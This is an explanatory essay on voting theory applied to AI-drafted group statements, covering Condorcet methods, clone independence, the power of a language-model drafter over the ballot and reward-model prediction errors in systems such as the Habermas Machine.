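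When a group of five divides into two camps, one camp always has a majority, so a Condorcet-consistent rule favours that camp's statement over a bland one. But a majority of three is easily lost if one of the five has no firm view. The camps may then have two members each, and a platitude could beat both their statements. In the Habermas Machine's simulated elections, one wrong prediction by the reward model could also let a platitude win.

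### When a platitude wins

Suppose a group of *n* people divides into camps, each with its own statement. Everyone ranks their own camp's statement first and prefers a platitude to any other camp's statement. In a vote between the platitude and the statement of a camp with *k* members, those *k* people vote against the platitude and the other *n* − *k* vote for it. The platitude wins if *n* − *k* is greater than *k*, so it wins if the camp contains less than half the group.

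The platitude therefore beats every camp's statement if no camp has half the members or more. It can then lose only to a statement with support from several camps, such as a concrete compromise that a majority prefers to it. A platitude is the Condorcet winner when no camp has a majority and nobody has put such a compromise on the ballot. (If one camp has exactly half the members, its statement and the platitude tie.)

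The first part of this condition is more likely to hold when a group has many camps. If the camps have four, three and three people, the platitude beats the largest camp's statement by 6 to 4 and each of the other two by 7 to 3, although nobody ranks it first. People may split into more camps over a broad question, such as "how should transport in the city improve?", than over a yes-or-no question about one charge.

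The derivation also assumes that people prefer a platitude to another camp's policy. Some may prefer a decision they dislike to no decision. If the two residents who prefer a trial would rather have the £10 charge than a statement that settles nothing, A beats P by 6 to 4 even when C is absent.

### The median voter

The idea that Condorcet winners are moderate has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Foley and Maskin (2025) explain it in a primer on Condorcet voting for the University of Chicago. The theorem applies when the candidates stand on a line and voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite position and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. When voters are ordered by favourite position, the median voter is the one in the middle, and her favourite candidate beats all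 the others.

Suppose that five residents' ideal charges are £0, £2, £5, £8 and £10, and that each amount is on the ballot. The median, £5, wins a majority against any other charge. The residents whose ideals are £0, £2 and £5 all vote for it against a higher charge, and those whose ideals are £5, £8 and £10 all vote for it against a lower one.

The winning charge is moderate, but it is as specific as any other amount. It is also moderate only relative to the group. If the members' ideal charges were £0, £8, £9, £10 and £10, the winner would be £9. Slatky's claim that Condorcet winners are "centrist by nature, regardless of the preferences of the electorate" is therefore too strong, and he accepts that a moderate can lose when one extreme has a majority.

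A platitude fits this model badly because it doesn't specify a charge, so it has no obvious position on the line. The original ballots fit a line in the order A, C, P, B, but only the votes, not P's wording ("transport should be fair to everyone"), justify putting P between the trial and no charge.

Some plausible ballots fit no line. Suppose supporters and opponents of the charge each think "fair" favours their own side. Supporters now rank the statements A, P, C, B, opponents rank them B, P, C, A, and the other two residents still rank them C, P, A, B. The trial (C) has to lie between the £10 charge (A) and no charge (B), because supporters rank B last and opponents rank A last. But P would have to be on A's side of C to fit the supporters' ballots and on B's side to fit the opponents' ballots, so no single line fits both groups.

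Black's theorem no longer applies. P now beats C by 8 to 2 and beats A and B by 6 to 4 each, so P, the platitude, is the Condorcet winner even though C is on the ballot and nobody ranks P first. With single-peaked preferences, at least one person must rank the Condorcet winner first, because it is the median voter's favourite.

Foley and Maskin report that real elections usually produce a Condorcet winner. There was one in 183 of 185 US ranked-choice elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. But those were contests between politicians, whose positions voters could at least roughly compare. The finding doesn't show that there would usually be a Condorcet winner among drafts that people interpret differently.

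### Should a candidate with few first choices win?

Electoral reformers disagree about whether a Condorcet winner with little first-choice support deserves to win. Instant-runoff voting, the main alternative to Condorcet-consistent rules in this dispute, usually elects the same candidate. *The Australian Vote* (2025) proves that an instant runoff always elects a Condorcet winner who has more than a third of first choices. According to *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), the methods produce different winners in a three-candidate race only if the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices.

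This happened in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Andy Montroll, a Democrat, would have beaten his Progressive rival by 4,067 votes to 3,477 and his Republican rival by 4,597 to 3,668. But he had only 29% of the vote when three candidates remained, so he was eliminated and the Progressive won. Slatky defends the result, arguing that Montroll had not made his case to enough people. He adds that where 80% to 90% of voters lean clearly to one side or the other, they might prefer a system that gives their own candidate some chance of winning to one that always elects the moderate.

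Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, offer a different defence. (Two of the four authors work for FairVote.) They distinguish two kinds of support for one candidate over another. Broad support includes everyone who ranks the first above the second, while core support leaves out people who prefer another major candidate to both.

Hyman and colleagues give the example of Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress. Nick Begich, a Republican, had broader support than either rival. Voters preferred him to the Democrat Mary Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to his fellow Republican Sarah Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. But 47,407 of those who preferred him to Palin had Peltola as their first choice. Begich had the fewest first choices, so the instant runoff eliminated him and elected Peltola. Hyman and colleagues defend this result by appealing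 to freedom of association. They argue that a party can choose its candidate without letting its opponents vote, and that a society may likewise decide that Democrats should not choose between two Republicans.

That argument is much weaker for a group statement, because the statement is supposed to speak for everyone. Opponents of the congestion charge would prefer no charge, but they still have a legitimate interest in whether the group asks for a £10 charge or a £5 trial.

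Foley and Maskin reply that Americans have an "obsession with first choices", perhaps because most of their elections let voters mark only a first choice. In their view, majority rule means that no candidate should win if most voters prefer a particular rival. They also argue that a contest between two serious candidates should not depend on what people think of a third. In one of their examples, Red has 45% of first choices, Blue 30% and Purple 25%, yet head to head Purple beats Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30. If Blue withdrew, Purple would have 55% of first choices without any voter changing their mind about Purple or Red.

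First choices depend in the same way on which drafts are on the list. C has two first choices out of ten. If the generator had not written A, its four supporters would have ranked C first, giving C six first choices and a majority. First-choice support is a poor test of a statement's merit because it depends partly on how many similar or more extreme drafts the generator wrote.

Defenders of instant-runoff voting also point out that disputed cases are uncommon, and FairVote's *Why I Prefer IRV to Condorcet* calls them "vanishingly rare". Foley and Maskin answer that the count leaves out moderates who decided not to run because they expected to lose. Their educated guess is that if the retiring Republican Rob Portman had stood as an independent in Ohio's 2022 Senate election, he would have had 16% of first choices but beaten the actual candidates head-to-head, by 54 to 46 and 60 to 40. No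 draft is withheld because it is expected to lose, so election data may underestimate how often the two methods would disagree about statements.

These replies do not refute Slatky's central point that beating every rival does not show that people like the winner. This matters more for statements than for politicians, because a platitude can win without settling any dispute, while even a mayor whom few people love has to make decisions. Instant-runoff voting does little to fix this, since it eliminated C as well as P when the ten residents used it.

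Condorcet methods also may not always produce more moderate results. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulated elections using a large survey of Americans' political views. When everyone ranked all four candidates in a simulated Alaska, the instant-runoff winner was on average 36% further from the median voter than the Condorcet winner. In most states, nearly all of the difference between the two methods disappeared when voters ranked only candidates whose views were fairly close to their own. The simulations with complete rankings are a better comparison for the Habermas Machine, where each person, or the reward model on her behalf, ranks every draft.

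McCune and colleagues also ran simulations in which each voter misjudged the candidates' positions at random, and the results changed little. These errors somewhat resemble the effect of ambiguity, but they blurred every candidate's position equally and did not make a candidate seem closer to voters' own views. The simulations therefore can't show whether one vague statement would gain an advantage over several clear ones.

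### How far from the best choice can the winner be?

A mathematical guarantee limits how badly a Condorcet winner can serve the group as a whole. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, represent each person's dissatisfaction with a candidate as the distance between them. The best candidate has the smallest total distance from all the voters. A voting rule that sees only rankings can't always identify that candidate, but a Condorcet winner's total distance is never more than three times the best candidate's.

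To see why, let W be the Condorcet winner, X the best candidate and *D* the distance between them. Suppose *w* of the *n* voters prefer W to X.

- Each of the *n* − *w* voters who prefer X is at most *D* further from W than from X. W's total is therefore at most (*n* − *w*)*D* larger than X's.
- Each of the *w* voters who prefer W is at least *D*/2 from X, since anyone closer to X than that would prefer it. X's total is therefore at least *wD*/2.

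The ratio of W's total to X's is at most 1 + 2(*n* − *w*)/*w*. This limit approaches 3 as the majority shrinks towards half, and is about 2.33 for a 6 to 4 majority.

The limit can be reached. Suppose six residents are 1 unit from both a platitude and a concrete proposal, and very slightly prefer the platitude. The other four agree with the proposal completely and are 2 units from the platitude. The platitude wins by 6 to 4 because the vote ignores how strongly each resident prefers one statement to the other. Its total distance from the residents is 6 + 8 = 14, compared with 6 for the proposal.

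No rule that chooses its winner from rankings without using chance can guarantee a ratio below 3. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) presents a rule that guarantees 3 even when there is no Condorcet winner. *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (Kempe, 2019) shows that the Schulze method's worst-case ratio grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so it may exceed 3 when the majorities form a cycle.

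The guarantee also assumes that voters honestly rank candidates by distance, and that the distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. This limits how much one statement can please two people who disagree. Suppose a rating of 7 means a distance of 0, a 6 means 1, and so on. A supporter of the charge is then 6 from B and an opponent is 0 from it, so their distances from any other statement must add up to at least 6. But each voter is only 2 from P, for a total of 4. Their distances from C are 1 and 3, which also add up to 4, so both statements please the two camps more than the model allows.

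An ambiguous statement can easily violate the assumption that each statement has a single location, because each camp judges its own interpretation of the words. Ranked ballots would not reveal this. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that every set of rankings is consistent with some set of distances, but those distances need not match how dissatisfied people really are. Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee concerns only dissatisfaction, so a platitude that everyone finds tolerable can score as well as a policy.

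## What happens when several candidates are paraphrases of one another?

A language model that writes 16 drafts from one set of opinions may not produce 16 different ideas. Its output tends to cluster around a few kinds of answer, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). The same idea can appear reworded, reordered or padded out, and the number of versions depends on the sampling as much as on what people want. Under some voting rules, the number of versions can change which statement wins.

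### What counts as a clone

Vote splitting is the most familiar form of the problem. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran against him as an independent. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two men won 182,442 votes together, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, became governor with 116,677.

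*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) gives a general test for whether near-duplicate candidates affect a voting rule's outcome. A set of clones is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outside candidate between any two members. A rule is independent of clones if deleting one clone changes neither whether any given candidate outside the set wins nor whether some member of the set wins.

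The test depends only on the ballots, not on the wording. In the congestion charge example, all ten residents rank C (the one-year £5 trial) next to P ("transport should be fair to everyone"), so the compromise and the platitude are clones, even though their texts have little in common. Awkwardly, if a clone-independent rule elects C and the organisers then delete C, the rule has to elect P. Two paraphrases, meanwhile, are no longer clones if even one voter ranks another statement between them.

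Plurality and the Borda count lack clone independence. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that instant-runoff voting is the only clone-independent rule among those that give points for each rank and repeatedly eliminate the lowest scorer. Schulze (2018) proved in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that his own method is also clone-independent.

Tideman designed another rule, Ranked Pairs, to handle clones. It takes the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest, accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle, and elects the statement that no other statement beats in the accepted results. Clones could still affect the result in a few cases under his version. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) removed these exceptions with a particular tie-breaking method.

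Participants may want to see for themselves that paraphrases make no difference. Berker and colleagues imagine an observer who can read the full record of a count but do only a fixed amount of calculation. They prove that organisers could lay out instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs in steps that let this observer see why a clone does not matter, but that no such layout exists for the Schulze method. Most participants in a process that uses Schulze would have to take it on trust that clones do not matter.

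### A second platitude

Suppose the generator adds P2, "everyone deserves fair transport", and every resident ranks it just below P. With five statements, the Borda count gives four points for first place and none for last.

| Statement | Borda points without P2 | Borda points with P2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: a £10 charge | 14 | 18 |
| B: no charge | 12 | 16 |
| C: a £5 trial | 18 | 24 |
| P: the platitude | 16 | 26 |
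| P2: its paraphrase | – | 16 |

P gains ten points because all ten residents rank it above P2. C gains only six, because the four opponents of the charge rank P2 above it. The winner changes from C to P, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Under the Schulze method, C still wins because it beats both P and P2 by 6 to 4.

Berker and colleagues call Borda "clone-positive", meaning that clones improve a candidate's chances. The size of the effect depends on how far voters agree about which clone is better. P wins outright only if at least nine of the ten residents rank it above P2. If they split five to five, P and P2 get 21 points each, and C wins with 24. A platitude therefore benefits most from a paraphrase that is worded slightly worse. The effect can also help a definite proposal. If the generator had instead written a slightly worse version of C, C would have beaten P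 by 28 points to 20.

Adding paraphrases can change the result of an approval vote if people approve a fixed share of the list. When each resident approves the top half of her ranking, C and P tie with six votes each on the original list of four. If the list gains two paraphrases of P that everyone ranks just below it, the top half becomes three statements, and P gets ten votes while C still gets six. Mean ratings and approval with a fixed cutoff avoid this problem if people rate a statement the same way whatever else is on the list.

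Under plurality, clones can instead hurt the statement they copy by splitting its votes. A paraphrase of P makes no difference because nobody ranks P first. But suppose the generator writes A2, a rewording of the £10 charge, and one of A's four supporters likes it slightly better than A. A drops to three first choices and A2 gets one, so B wins with four instead of tying with A. An instant runoff reunites the split votes. It eliminates P first, then A2, whose ballot moves to A. It then eliminates C, and A beats B by 6 to 4, as it did without the paraphrase.

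### Paraphrases that are nearly clones

Voters will not always rank two paraphrases next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) gives two measures of how close a pair is to being perfect clones, which every voter ranks next to each other. The first, α, is the share of voters who rank another candidate between the two. Removing these voters would make the pair perfect clones. The second, β, is the average number of candidates that voters rank between the two, which equals the average number of swaps of adjacent candidates needed per voter to bring the pair together. Both measures are 0 for perfect clones.

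On the ten residents' original ballots, A and P have an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.8, because eight residents put one statement between them. A and B also have an α of 0.8, but their β is 1.6, because eight residents put two statements between them. On a short list, some pair will always be fairly close. With *m* candidates, the average α over all pairs is always (*m* − 2)/*m*. For four statements that is one half, so at least one pair must be adjacent on at least half the ballots.

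Delemazure first considers a strict requirement for nearly cloned pairs. Deleting one member of the pair should not change the winner, unless that member was winning, in which case the other should win. No rule that follows the majority in a two-way race can meet this requirement, however close the pair is. Suppose 101 people vote on three charges. Fifty rank them £10, £5, £0, fifty rank them £0, £5, £10, and one ranks them £10, £0, £5. Only the last person ranks another charge between £10 and £5. If £10 wins and the organisers delete it, £5 should win, but £0 beats £5 by 51 to 50. Electing £5 or £0 leads to a similar contradiction.

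A weaker requirement is that deleting at least one of the two candidates should be harmless. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze all fail even this requirement when the two are not perfect clones, however small the difference. In one of Delemazure's examples, scaled to 1,000 voters, only 13 people rank another statement between a statement W and its paraphrase W2.

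| Head-to-head result | Margin |
|---|---|
| W beats W2 | 980 |
| W2 beats Y | 12 |
| Y beats W | 8 |
| W beats Z | 4 |
| Z beats W2 | 2 |
| Y and Z tie | 0 |

Y beats W directly by 8, but the chain from W through W2 to Y has a strength of 12, so Schulze elects W. If the organisers delete W2, that chain disappears and Y wins. If they delete W, Z wins. The idea that W and W2 share therefore wins only when both are on the ballot. Ranked Pairs gives the same three results.

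The weaker requirement is easier to meet in simpler elections. With three candidates, and as long as the rule produces a single winner, Ranked Pairs and Schulze always meet it, and instant-runoff voting meets it when no more than a third of voters rank the other candidate between the two paraphrases. With any number of candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule meets it if there is a Condorcet winner, because at most one of the pair can be that winner, and deleting the other leaves it unbeaten.

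Delemazure extends this result to elections with a small Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. If the set has at most three members and no head-to-head contest is tied, Ranked Pairs and Schulze meet the weaker requirement. Suppose W and W2 are paraphrases, and W beats W2, W2 beats Y, and Y beats W. If Y wins, deleting W2 leaves Y ahead of W. If W or W2 wins, deleting W leaves W2 ahead of Y. Most real elections with many voters have a Condorcet winner or a Smith set of at most three. But the result guarantees only that omitting one of the two paraphrases is harmless, and a generator that writes just one version may omit the one whose absence changes the outcome.

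No one knows whether any sensible rule can do better with four or more candidates. Delemazure suggests trying rules that use chance, so that a near-clone might shift each candidate's probability of winning only slightly. One existing rule of this kind, the maximal lottery, does not achieve that. It chooses the winner at random, with probabilities such that no other lottery would have a majority advantage over it on average. Halpern and colleagues note that exact clones do not affect it but near-clones can, however similar they are.

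### Clones in the Habermas Machine's elections

Delemazure looked for clones in 2,581 elections from the Habermas Machine's data. In each election, five people ranked four statements. At least one pair of perfect clones appeared in 943 of the elections (36.5%), compared with the 17.3% expected if voters ranked the statements at random.

One likely reason is that the machine wrote all four statements from the same opinions. But many groups also came close to agreeing on the whole ranking. If five people rank four statements identically, each statement forms a pair of clones with the one ranked next to it, even if one is a platitude and the other a definite proposal. The 36.5% therefore doesn't measure how often the machine wrote paraphrases. Measuring that would require comparing the texts. In Scottish local elections, where party labels give an independent check on similarity, 99.4% of the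 closest pairs belonged to the same party. None of those 1,070 elections contained perfect clones, because each had far more voters who might rank another candidate between the two.

Delemazure then deleted statements and recounted the Habermas Machine ballots under four rules. The first three columns below give the share of pairs for which the result stayed the same. In a near-clone pair, exactly one of the five voters separates the two statements. The last column gives the share of elections in which deleting any one losing statement left the result unchanged.

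| Rule | Perfect clones | Near-clones, either deletion | Near-clones, at least one deletion | Any losing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 100% | 85% | 96% | 90% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 93% | 78% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 92% | 74% |

Delemazure did not test Schulze, the Habermas Machine's rule, but expects it to behave much like Ranked Pairs. If so, it keeps much of its protection against near-clones even without the formal guarantee. When deleting either of two near-clones had to be harmless, the two clone-independent rules failed in 15% to 17% of cases, compared with 27% to 29% for Borda and plurality. Many of those failures probably came from deleting the winner and expecting its near-clone to take over, which is demanding when one voter in five may have ranked the two far apart.

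The high figures in the third column are less informative about clones. Instant-runoff voting failed the weaker test for 5% of pairs that two of the five voters separated, but for only 3% of pairs that all five separated. In the second group, one statement was often near the bottom of everyone's ranking, so removing it made no difference. Delemazure concludes that the weaker requirement may be too weak to be very meaningful.

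The last column is more relevant to a generator that happens to write an extra draft. At least one losing statement affected the result in 22% of elections under Borda, but in only 5% under Ranked Pairs. These figures come from people's rankings of four statements, whereas the machine's simulated elections have 16 drafts. With 16, the average pair is separated by at least one other draft on 87.5% of ballots. Small errors in the reward model's scores could also place another draft between two paraphrases that a person would have ranked together. Delemazure's survival rates may therefore be too high for the simulated stage, where most drafts are eliminated.

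### Ninety-nine neutral drafts and one insult

Chooi and colleagues call clone independence "brittle" because it applies only when every voter ranks the clones next to one another. They also object to its effect when that condition holds. In their example of 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority, suppose that 51 of 100 voters prefer the insulting draft and that everyone regards the neutral drafts as interchangeable. Under a clone-independent rule, deleting 98 of the neutral drafts would not change which kind of statement wins. The insulting draft would beat the one remaining neutral draft by 51 to 49, so it also wins when all 100 drafts are included.

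Chooi and colleagues think the choice should take into account how often the generator writes a statement, because a rare one is probably a fringe one. Their alternative, the proportional veto core, lets a coalition block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the generator's output to it. Larger coalitions need a smaller share. Under this rule, the 49 voters could block the insult.

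Majority rule causes most of the harm in this example, since the insult would still win by 51 to 49 against a single neutral draft. Switching to a familiar rule that lacks clone independence would not reliably protect the minority either. Under plurality, the insult wins with 51 first choices, and it could win with 40 if the other 60 voters spread theirs across the neutral drafts. In that case the insult would lose under Schulze, because 60 voters prefer every neutral draft to it. Under Borda, the insult gets 5,049 points and the neutral drafts average 4,949, so the minority would be protected only if enough voters happened to favour the same neutral draft.

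Rarity is also a poor guide when the common drafts are platitudes. Suppose the generator writes 99 versions of "transport should be fair to everyone" and one £5 trial. In the congestion charge example, six of the ten residents prefer the trial to the platitude, and clone independence ensures that the trial wins however many versions of the platitude there are. If drafts were instead judged against the generator's distribution, the four opponents could block the trial because they prefer 99% of the drafts to it, even though they rate it only one point below the platitude. Chooi and colleagues accept that the distribution of drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. A generator that tends strongly towards safe, general text might not meet that condition.

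Clone independence is worth having because it stops a generator from changing the result through repetition, as in the paraphrase example. But it does not protect a minority from a majority, as the insult example shows, so it is not enough on its own. Removing duplicates before the vote would not protect the minority either, because the insult can win without duplicates.

### Paraphrases in training data

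Near-duplicates can also distort what a model learns about people's preferences. Developers commonly fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's pairwise comparisons of answers. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the learned scores put the answers in Borda order, where an answer ranks highly if people usually prefer it to another answer picked at random from the data.

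In the congestion charge example, C wins 60% of such comparisons on the original list and P wins 53%. Adding P2 leaves C at 60% but raises P to 65%, so the model would learn to score the platitude above the trial. Halpern and colleagues also report a classic criticism of Borda, that it favours bland answers with wide but lukewarm acceptance over distinctive ones that divide people. Training of this kind may therefore favour platitudes even without paraphrases.

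*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that under the standard method, adding a near-duplicate of an existing answer can substantially change the learned scores, however similar the two are. The paper's remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one example, three answers sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third is added, it and the original share a weight of about 0.42, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The paper proves that this weighting makes the scores robust, provided that people's preferences change gradually as answers become less similar.

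Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions that featured romance got the highest average score. After they added near-duplicates to the data, descriptions that featured art scored highest. The weighted method's scores barely changed. They built this case to show that the problem can occur, and they draw no conclusion about how common it is in practice.

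The Borda result is about models that give each answer one score for the whole group, so it does not apply directly to the Habermas Machine's reward model, which scores drafts separately for each participant.

For group statements, the remedy would need a measure of similarity that matches how people judge the text. "Residents should be exempt" and "residents should not be exempt" differ by one word, so a model that compares texts might rate them as similar. The weighting would then treat them as near-duplicates, although a resident who supports one would reject the other.

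## How much does the vote decide when a machine writes the candidates?

A clone-independent voting rule stops a generator from changing the result by adding copies of a statement, but no rule can elect a statement the generator didn't produce. Political scientists call control over the options agenda power. Blair and Larson point out that collecting free-form opinions can reduce the organisers' agenda power, since participants no longer have to choose from a preset list. But that power may shift to the language model, because its statements emphasise some parts of people's opinions over others and make trade-offs in ways that are hard to inspect.

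### The power to propose

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out how much a proposer gains by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the median voter wants a £4 congestion charge, the city has no charge, and an official who wants the highest possible charge can put one amount to a majority vote. If the median voter cares only about how far a charge is from her ideal, she prefers anything between £0 and £8 to no charge. The official can propose just under £8 and win, although a majority would rather have £4. The official's power depends on what happens if the proposal fails. If the city already charged £3, the official could get no more than £5.

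The alternative to a group statement may be no statement at all. Suppose a drafter offers the ten residents one of their four statements, and a majority must prefer it to no statement. If every resident rates "no statement" at 2, then A (the £10 charge) passes by 6 to 4, C (the £5 trial) and P ("transport should be fair to everyone") pass unanimously, and only B (no charge) fails. If they all rate it at 4, only C and P pass. If they all rate it above 5 but below 6, every resident votes against P and only C passes. A group can therefore reject a platitude if it is content to end without a statement, but if it badly wants a statement, the drafter has a wide choice. The Habermas Machine does not put "no statement" on the ballot.

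A drafter who has to offer at least two of the four statements can still choose which ones, and there are 11 possible lists. If the residents then decide by head-to-head majorities, C wins on all seven lists that include it. P wins on three of the other four, and A wins when its only rival is B. The drafter can therefore get any statement except B adopted, and dropping C from the full list is enough to make P win.

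McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control*, showed that control over a sequence of votes can be even more powerful. His theorem applies when options differ on at least two dimensions, such as the size of a charge and the number of exemptions, voters prefer options closer to their ideal, and every option loses to some other option in a majority vote. A chain of options then connects any two, with each beating the one before it by majority vote. Someone who knows everybody's preferences and controls the order of voting can therefore lead the group to any option, provided that people vote sincerely and the votes can continue for as long as necessary.

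For a simpler example that uses money instead of distances, suppose three districts are dividing £9 million and each wants as much as possible.

| Proposal | District X | District Y | District Z | Who prefers it to the previous proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £3m | £3m | £3m | – |
| First vote | £4m | £5m | £0 | X and Y |
| Second vote | £5m | £0 | £4m | X and Z |
| Third vote | £0 | £1m | £8m | Y and Z |

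X and Y would both prefer the original equal split to the final result, but they never get to choose between them.

The Schulze method compares all the statements at once, so it gives a drafter no such control within one ballot. The danger arises when a system replaces its winner round after round. The Habermas Machine has only two rounds, and participants can choose the first winner over the revised one, so a drafter has little opportunity to steer the result. A system with many rounds would give a drafter more opportunity, especially since a reward model could predict people's preferences, which McKelvey's strategist needs to know.

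### Sixty unread drafts

In each round of the Habermas Machine, predicted rankings remove 60 of the 64 drafts, and participants rank the remaining four. For a group of five, this takes 320 predictions, one per person for each draft. Over both rounds, participants see 8 of 128 drafts.

Random prediction errors would do limited damage. Suppose three members of a group of five prefer the trial to the platitude, and the reward model predicts each person's preference correctly 75% of the time. If its errors are independent, a simulated election between the two statements elects the trial about 62% of the time. With fresh errors in each of the four simulated elections, the chance that at least one elects the trial is 98%, and the participants can then choose it. But if the model makes the same errors every time, the chance stays at 62%. Repeated errors are likely, since the same model predicts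 the same people's reactions to similar drafts in all four elections.

A bias shared across participants would be worse. Suppose the public is split equally into three camps, each of which ranks its own policy first and the same platitude second. Two thirds of people would then prefer the platitude to any given camp's policy. A reward model that learned what people like on average, but little about how their opinions differ, would predict that every participant ranks the platitude first. In a group where three of the five members belong to one camp, real votes would elect that camp's policy over the platitude by 3 to 2, but the predicted votes would elect the platitude by 5 to 0. All four simulated elections would go the same way, so the participants would have to choose among four platitudes.

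Existing evidence about the Habermas Machine's reward model does not rule out this bias. The model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but that comparison doesn't show how often either was wrong. A model could also do better than chance just by learning which kinds of draft are popular. Testing for the bias would require comparing the reward model with a version that is not given participants' opinions.

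Research on other systems suggests that models can learn individuals' preferences, though imperfectly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Researchers trained language models on some of these choices to predict others. The models did better than a rule that assumed people always back the proposals of the candidate who shares their political orientation. But the options were specific policies, so the experiment does not show whether models can tell when someone would prefer a compromise to a platitude.

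Blair and Larson tested a rougher method on 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements. They measured how likely a language model was to produce each statement as a paraphrase of a person's opinion. These likelihoods matched people's ratings better when the model was given more of the opinion, but the match was still fairly weak when it was given the whole text.

In the published example about compulsory voting, the researchers put statements from four versions of the system on the group's ballot. According to the LessWrong explainer, the second-round winner came from a version that skipped the simulated election. The group preferred this draft to one that had passed through that filter, which suggests the filter may remove statements a group would choose, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

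Because the generator writes the options on the ballot, it can also favour one person's wording. Blair and Larson reprint the Habermas Machine's statements on three questions. The statement on Britain's ties to Europe takes nearly all its reasoning from one participant, almost word for word, and the statement on eating animals borrows just as heavily from another. Neither is a platitude, but voters would not have been able to tell from the ballot whose opinion they were reading. People could also try to manipulate a drafting model through the text they submit.

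Revel and Pénigaud object to predicted preferences, and more accurate predictions would not answer their objections. People often form a preference while considering a question, and the framing and the available options can change it. A reward model infers preferences from an earlier opinion, by a process that participants cannot interpret. Revel and Pénigaud also warn against treating any representation as a perfect expression of what people want, because its defenders could then dismiss opponents by claiming that it expresses what those opponents want too.

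Revel and Pénigaud propose an alternative in which a language model would help each person reflect on the question, then summarize where people agree and disagree, possibly without predicting votes. This would avoid a hidden election, but it would give the drafter more power in one respect, because no vote could correct a bad draft. They accept that the method would be hard to interpret, and they argue that its results should inform public discussion instead of binding anyone.

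### Statements written by participants

Another solution is to let participants write the candidates. If one of the two residents who prefer a trial could submit C, it would not matter if a generator failed to produce it. Pol.is, where participants vote on one another's statements, works this way.

Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, begins similarly but later uses a language model. As Revel and Pénigaud describe it, participants write opinions and vote on some of those written by others. Software predicts the missing votes, with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%, and selects opinions with support across demographic groups. A language model condenses these into new statements, which experts review and participants then vote on and rank.

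Letting everyone write statements does not remove the need for a filter, because people can't vote on all of them. If 1,000 people each submit one statement and vote on 50, they cast only 5% of the possible votes, and the platform has to predict the rest. It can make fewer predictions by showing everyone the same few statements, but then whoever chooses those statements has agenda power.

Participants' control over the final wording also differs between the two systems. On Pol.is, a participant writes the winning text. On Remesh, a resident might propose "a £5 trial with exemptions for carers", and the language model might condense it to "a fair approach to charging". She could vote against the new wording, but could vote for her own only if it also reached the final ballot.

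### Agents that write and vote

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents represent people in discussions. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of the user's views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion on the user's behalf and rank the proposed group statements. It can also propose a statement if an important position seems to be missing. The Schulze method then determines the winner.

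This lets many agents propose a missing compromise, but language models still do most of the writing and all of the initial voting. Users can correct what their agents submit, but of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

The site's treatment of late statements creates another problem. When an agent proposes a new statement, the site inserts it at the middle rank of every existing ballot until the other agents reconsider their rankings. A statement can win from that position, although Low and colleagues consider it an unbiased starting point. Suppose the ten residents have ranked only A, B and P, and the site inserts a new statement in second place on every ballot. The new statement beats A and B by 6 to 4 and P by 8 to 2, so it becomes the Condorcet winner before any agent has judged it.

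Low and colleagues compared the site's winners with statements from nine other methods, using the same opinions from ten discussions. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as judges. To measure representativeness, the judges read each agent's profile and opinion and chose between a method's statement and a baseline statement written by a single model. They also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Six of the ten methods appear below, with GPT's result first and Claude's second.

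| Who writes and who chooses | Preferred to the baseline | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze picks | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry picks | 57%, 88% | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 varied drafts, agents rank | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |
| Agents write from their own user's viewpoint and rank | 20%, 37% | 1.8, 1.5 |
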